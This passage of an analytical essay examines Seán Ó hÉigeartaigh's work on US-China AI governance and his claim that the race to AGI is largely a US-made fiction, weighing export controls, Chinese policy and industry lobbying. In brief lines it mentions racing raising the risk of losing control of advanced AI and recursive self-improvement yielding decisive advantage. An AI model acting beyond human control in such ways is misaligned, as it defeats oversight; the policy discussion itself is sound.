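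There was also some progress on translation. The 2020 paper appeared in Chinese, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Governance, ethics and responsible innovation* lists a translation series among AI:FAR's initiatives, alongside ChinUK, joint papers and workshops, but does not mention a student exchange programme. The 2020 paper had also named the AI, Ethics, and Society conference as one that should be held outside the United States more often. It has since met in Oxford, Montreal and Madrid, though these locations help European and Canadian researchers more than those in Beijing.

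Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-chairs the international AI governance programme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the Centre for Science and Policy. China Daily (2025) reports that he was co-lead of an AI safety and governance programme at a separate body, the World Internet Conference, and called for more inclusive AI at its meeting in Hong Kong in April 2025. The World Internet Conference has its headquarters in Beijing, and its founders include Alibaba, Tencent and China's national internet emergency response centre (China Daily, 2025).

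These positions bring Ó hÉigeartaigh close to powerful people. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025). President Xi Jinping gave the opening address a year later, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Zeng sits on China's national committee for AI governance, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. An academic with a foreign colleague on such a committee has a better chance of being heard. But Ó hÉigeartaigh may also be hearing a government's preferred view, and his presence may lend its event some credibility.

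Later in April 2025 he attended a conference on AI safety research in Singapore (SCAI, *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH*, 2025). The participants, who included researchers from China and the United States, produced the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems in use. It is a fair example of agreement on practice, although listing useful research commits a government to much less than accepting a limit on what it may build.

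### When governments disagree

The 2020 paper is least useful where the obstacle is a conflict of interest, because two governments that both want to set the rules can understand each other well and still be rivals. Cheng and Zeng (2023; Jinghan Zeng, not Yi Zeng) argue in *Shaping AI's Future?* that China seeks leadership in AI governance partly to regulate AI at home and partly to gain power over international norms and agendas.

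Ó hÉigeartaigh's later comments also complicate the claim about misunderstanding. He told the writer Miranda Gabbott that people were using the need to "stay ahead of China" to justify moving too fast. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott reports his view that many technologists were playing up the race deliberately. If he is right, they are not acting out of confusion, and a more accurate translation would do little to change their minds.

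Two government decisions show how little protection academic contacts provide. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a new group of government bodies that test advanced AI, first met in San Francisco. Its members were nine countries and the European Union, and it included no Chinese institution. Britain was a member, although it had invited China to Bletchley Park a year earlier. One practical reason for China's absence is that it had no official equivalent at the time, but this explanation became weaker in February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart.

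In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It accused the academy of supporting China's military modernisation, which the academy denied. Yi Zeng had founded the academy's centre for AI ethics, and the academy had published the Beijing AI Principles, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had cited as evidence of shared values. If the accusation was mistaken, it was an example of the misunderstanding they had warned about, and years of joint workshops had not prevented it. If it was correct, outsiders could have learned little about the academy's military links from its principles on privacy and human dignity.

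The listing restricts trade but does not stop researchers from meeting or publishing together. Governments can also make collaboration harder. Gabbott notes that in 2018 the Trump administration considered barring all Chinese students. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, more than 42 per cent of those of Chinese descent working in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them. American and Chinese researchers still wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, though the number had fallen as tensions rose.

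Ó hÉigeartaigh answers such doubts by comparing this work to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. American and Soviet scientists were "sharing perspectives all the way through", he told Gabbott, even when cooperation between their governments seemed very distant. The 2020 paper similarly argues that networks of experts who develop a common understanding of a problem, which political scientists call epistemic communities, helped shape Cold War arms control and the protection of the ozone layer.

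The comparison is a response to the claim that talking is pointless while governments are hostile. Pugwash helped prepare the ground for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Singapore meeting was only a month after the Entity List decision. But the Cuban missile crisis had already given both leaders a strong reason to want the 1963 treaty. The scientists had ideas ready, but they could not have supplied that reason themselves.

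AI also differs from nuclear testing in ways that make the scientists' job harder. Other countries could detect fallout from a test in the atmosphere, but a company can train a powerful model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Many of the Pugwash scientists had also worked on the weapons they were discussing. Much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI is now inside companies, which a Cambridge programme that works with Chinese academics reaches only indirectly.

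## The argument that China is not racing to AGI, 2025 to 2026

In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race was dangerous whether or not anyone was racing. By 2025 he was making the stronger claim that the race people in Washington usually described was largely a fiction. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which became a chapter of Rangeley and Fairfax's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote him in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* as saying that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

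Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a fiction that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to dominate the world permanently. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he writes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that China and the United States are rivals in AI.

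The 2025 claim is a reply to people who say that everyone talks about a race because there is one. It is also easier to refute than the 2018 warning, because the discovery that China was racing would disprove only the 2025 claim.

### The evidence from China

Ó hÉigeartaigh set out the evidence with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, in a 2025 article for The Wire China. They write that the Chinese government is trying to move the economy away from low-cost exports and hopes that adopting AI will make firms more productive. When models from Zhipu and DeepSeek caught up with Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption harder, through a programme called the AI+ Initiative.

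That programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Yi-Ling Liu points out in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China does say it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", so the phrase may commit China to less than the English translation suggests.

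Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also see no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and a government set on reaching AGI first would probably pool them in one project. Transformer likewise reports no concerted move by the Chinese state to centralise computing power.

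According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near and regard current methods as promising but probably inadequate. Some prominent scientists, including Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think that true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. Zhu's position fits this argument imperfectly, though, because he runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and seems to doubt the American route to AGI more than the goal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said AGI interested some people but did not drive Communist Party policy.

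The last part of the case is that American companies openly say they are trying to build AGI and spend accordingly. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in written testimony in April 2026 that Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest about $53bn over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650bn in 2026 alone. That is an average of roughly $160bn each, about nine times Alibaba's yearly rate.

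Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that China is taking the risks of AI seriously. They cite work on a national AI law and a 2024 proposal for an "AI security oversight system". Lawfare reports that more than 700 generative models had gone through an official filing process by the end of 2025, and takes this as proof that a fast-moving industry can operate under review before release. But China's rules also serve as political censorship, and a model that avoids every forbidden topic can still be dangerous in other ways.

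### Intent and capability

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so the claim that China is not racing can only be about the Chinese state. Even then, low spending is weak evidence of what the state or the companies want, because American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) attributes China's focus on cheap, widely used AI to constraints that are "due in large part to US export controls". CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* suggests that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. It quotes Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who called the shortage of chips and computing power "the most severe problem". Chan also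 blames the controls, along with a shortage of capital. If these accounts are right, the spending gap is partly due to these limits rather than to Chinese companies' choices.

China's behaviour when it can get the chips is a better test. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government discouraged its own laboratories from buying it, although it was better than any domestic chip available to them. Lawfare calls this the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI. It is good evidence that the government does not expect AGI within a year or two, because accepting worse chips would be a serious mistake if it did. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, since a government expecting a twenty-year contest might also refuse foreign chips to build up its own industry. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called AI "a strategic technology" and urged officials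 to master high-end chips, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

Chinese models are also not far behind. In his testimony, Chan put the best of them behind the leading American models "by several months or more". This shows capability, but not necessarily an attempt to reach AGI first, since AI knowledge is "leaky" and rivals quickly copy it, according to another article in Lawfare. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI also release leading models openly, which slightly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading. A government that believed the leading model would bring world dominance would have good reason to stop companies from giving their best ones away. But a country with models only several months behind could join a race soon after deciding to, so the lack of any sign that China has decided to do so is only moderately reassuring.

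China could be racing in secret, since public documents are an imperfect guide to what governments intend. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's officials had talked publicly about ethics and jobs, but in private had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. Someone who reads only China's published plans could similarly miss its private aims. But a secret project would need a great many scarce chips. *Triple Risk* also notes that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, although China has reportedly advised its AI leaders not to travel to the United States.

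China's interest in cooperation is open to a similar doubt. A country that is behind benefits if the leader slows down, so it might favour caution without being worried about the technology. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, alleges a coordinated Chinese campaign to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. His group gets money from Meta, which has its own reasons to want them built. Still, the general point about incentives is sound. Countries often sign arms control treaties out of self-interest, so the doubt is a reason to insist on agreements that each side can check, rather than to refuse talks.

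Some observers think the race between governments is real. The historian Niall Ferguson, in a working paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh could accept much of this if the second race is for military and economic strength in general. The disagreement is over whether the Chinese government is also trying to reach AGI first. The H200 decision and the lack of a central project favour Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that it is not, at least for now.

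### Why the story could make itself true

The strongest race narrative depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which describes a lead sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination".

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains how a small lead could grow into one this large. If one country's AI systems learn to do AI research themselves, they build better systems, which do the research faster still, and an initial lead of a few months grows into many years' worth of progress. Because the size of the gap is what matters, a rival that always stays close behind is unlikely to end up powerless.

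The writer Dan Wang doubts that the gap would become so large. He argues in a piece published by the Lowy Institute that Chinese laboratories would probably follow American ones to superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. The lag Chan describes is short enough to fit Wang's view, but it would matter more if AI research suddenly sped up.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, share the assumption of people who want to race, that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, but conclude that it makes racing extremely dangerous. The other countries would have a strong reason to attack before superintelligence arrived. Racing also makes it more likely that the winner loses control of what it builds.

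Ó hÉigeartaigh still worries, as he did in 2018, that describing such a race could start one. American officials who believe that China is racing may loosen safety rules, cut off China's supply of chips and announce that they intend to dominate. Chinese officials who had thought of AI as something like electricity may then conclude that the Americans know something they do not, and start the AGI project the Americans feared. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, which would be an obvious reason for China to start its own.

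There is some sign that this is beginning. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. That is one person's account, and no Chinese AGI project has followed.

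He also sees a danger in the two sides holding different beliefs about AGI. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held "vastly different conceptions of the destructive capacity of nuclear weapons". This complicates his own case, because Chinese officials' doubts about AGI may keep them from racing, but people who doubt that a technology will soon be dangerous also have less reason to sign a treaty limiting it.

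Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument reflects his concern with human extinction. "The world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction," he writes in his chapter on the race. His 2025 review of the academic literature, *Extinction of the Human Species*, divides the possible causes into natural ones, such as an asteroid impact, and human-made ones, such as war and advanced AI. Nobody can work out the probability of extinction from AI using past cases, as astronomers can for asteroids, because there have been none.

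### Who told the story, and what they wanted

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released "When the Chips Are Down", a paper on how the American technology industry has used the narrative of an AI race with China. Liu's article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws on much of the same research. She uses newspaper advertisements, lobbying documents, congressional testimony and interviews with China specialists, and traces how people and money move between companies and government.

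In her account, the narrative took hold after China's 2017 AI plan. Companies soon used it to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors used it to call for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249m Pentagon deal in 2022.

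Under Biden, AGI became central to policy, as some officials came to believe that it might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. The main result was export controls. Those who influenced this policy included the think tanks RAND and CSET, which both received money from Open Philanthropy, and Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors are therefore partly tracing the influence of the field he helped to build. Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so she is writing critically about an organisation that helps to pay for her work.

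Trump's advisers still described AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. This goal favoured selling chips abroad, including to China. *Triple Risk* takes the decision to allow H200 exports as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced to AGI either, which strengthens the view that the AGI race is mainly between companies.

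Opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 used the race narrative to campaign against it in 2024. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

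Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It is unclear how much the warnings about China contributed. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models whether or not they were used in risky ways, and California passed a narrower safety law a year later despite similar warnings. The campaign is still good evidence that investors thought the argument would persuade people.

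OpenAI's 2025 submission to the US government on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal, including faster building of data centres, more use of AI by government and freedom to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI wrote that without that freedom, "America loses". According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Sam Altman had already told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

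A race with China would justify some of the proposals more than others. Computing power plainly affects who has the best models, so a real race would be a reason to build data centres. It would be a much weaker reason to leave authors unpaid, since the government could let companies use their books and still require payment. A reader should discount the threat when a company uses it to justify everything it already wanted. But a claim can benefit a company and still be true. Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race, and only evidence from China can settle whether they are right.

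Most companies in Liu's account have used China to argue for fewer restrictions, and Nvidia called export controls "misguided". Anthropic, a partial exception, has asked for tighter controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). In May 2026, during Trump's visit to China, Anthropic published a paper arguing that closing loopholes in the controls could secure a lasting American lead through 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026).

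Anthropic's position is consistent with self-interest too. It loses little from the controls because it does not sell chips, and it benefits if Chinese competitors cannot buy them. But Amodei has described a large lead as a way for democracies to offer authoritarian countries a share in AI's benefits in return for reform. By Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, a sincere believer may be as dangerous as a cynical lobbyist, because Chinese officials will react to the policy whatever its motive.

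### Reception and talks

Academics who oppose racing have readily taken up the argument. *Triple Risk*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, cites both the chapter and the 2026 paper and adopts their main conclusion, that only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were already close to his view, having doubted in *Against racing to AGI* that such a race was under way. Two of the four people who wrote *The three main doctrines*, which quotes him at length, list addresses at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Analysts who favour strict export controls have been harder to persuade. The CSIS report still routinely refers to "the AI race".

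Official contact between the US and Chinese governments has moved more slowly than the debate. In spring 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they were considering formal talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. Around the same time Bessent wrote on X that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. In October 2026, five months after Trump's visit, *Triple Risk* still recommended that governments bring Chinese experts into existing international AI safety forums, calling this "an important first step".
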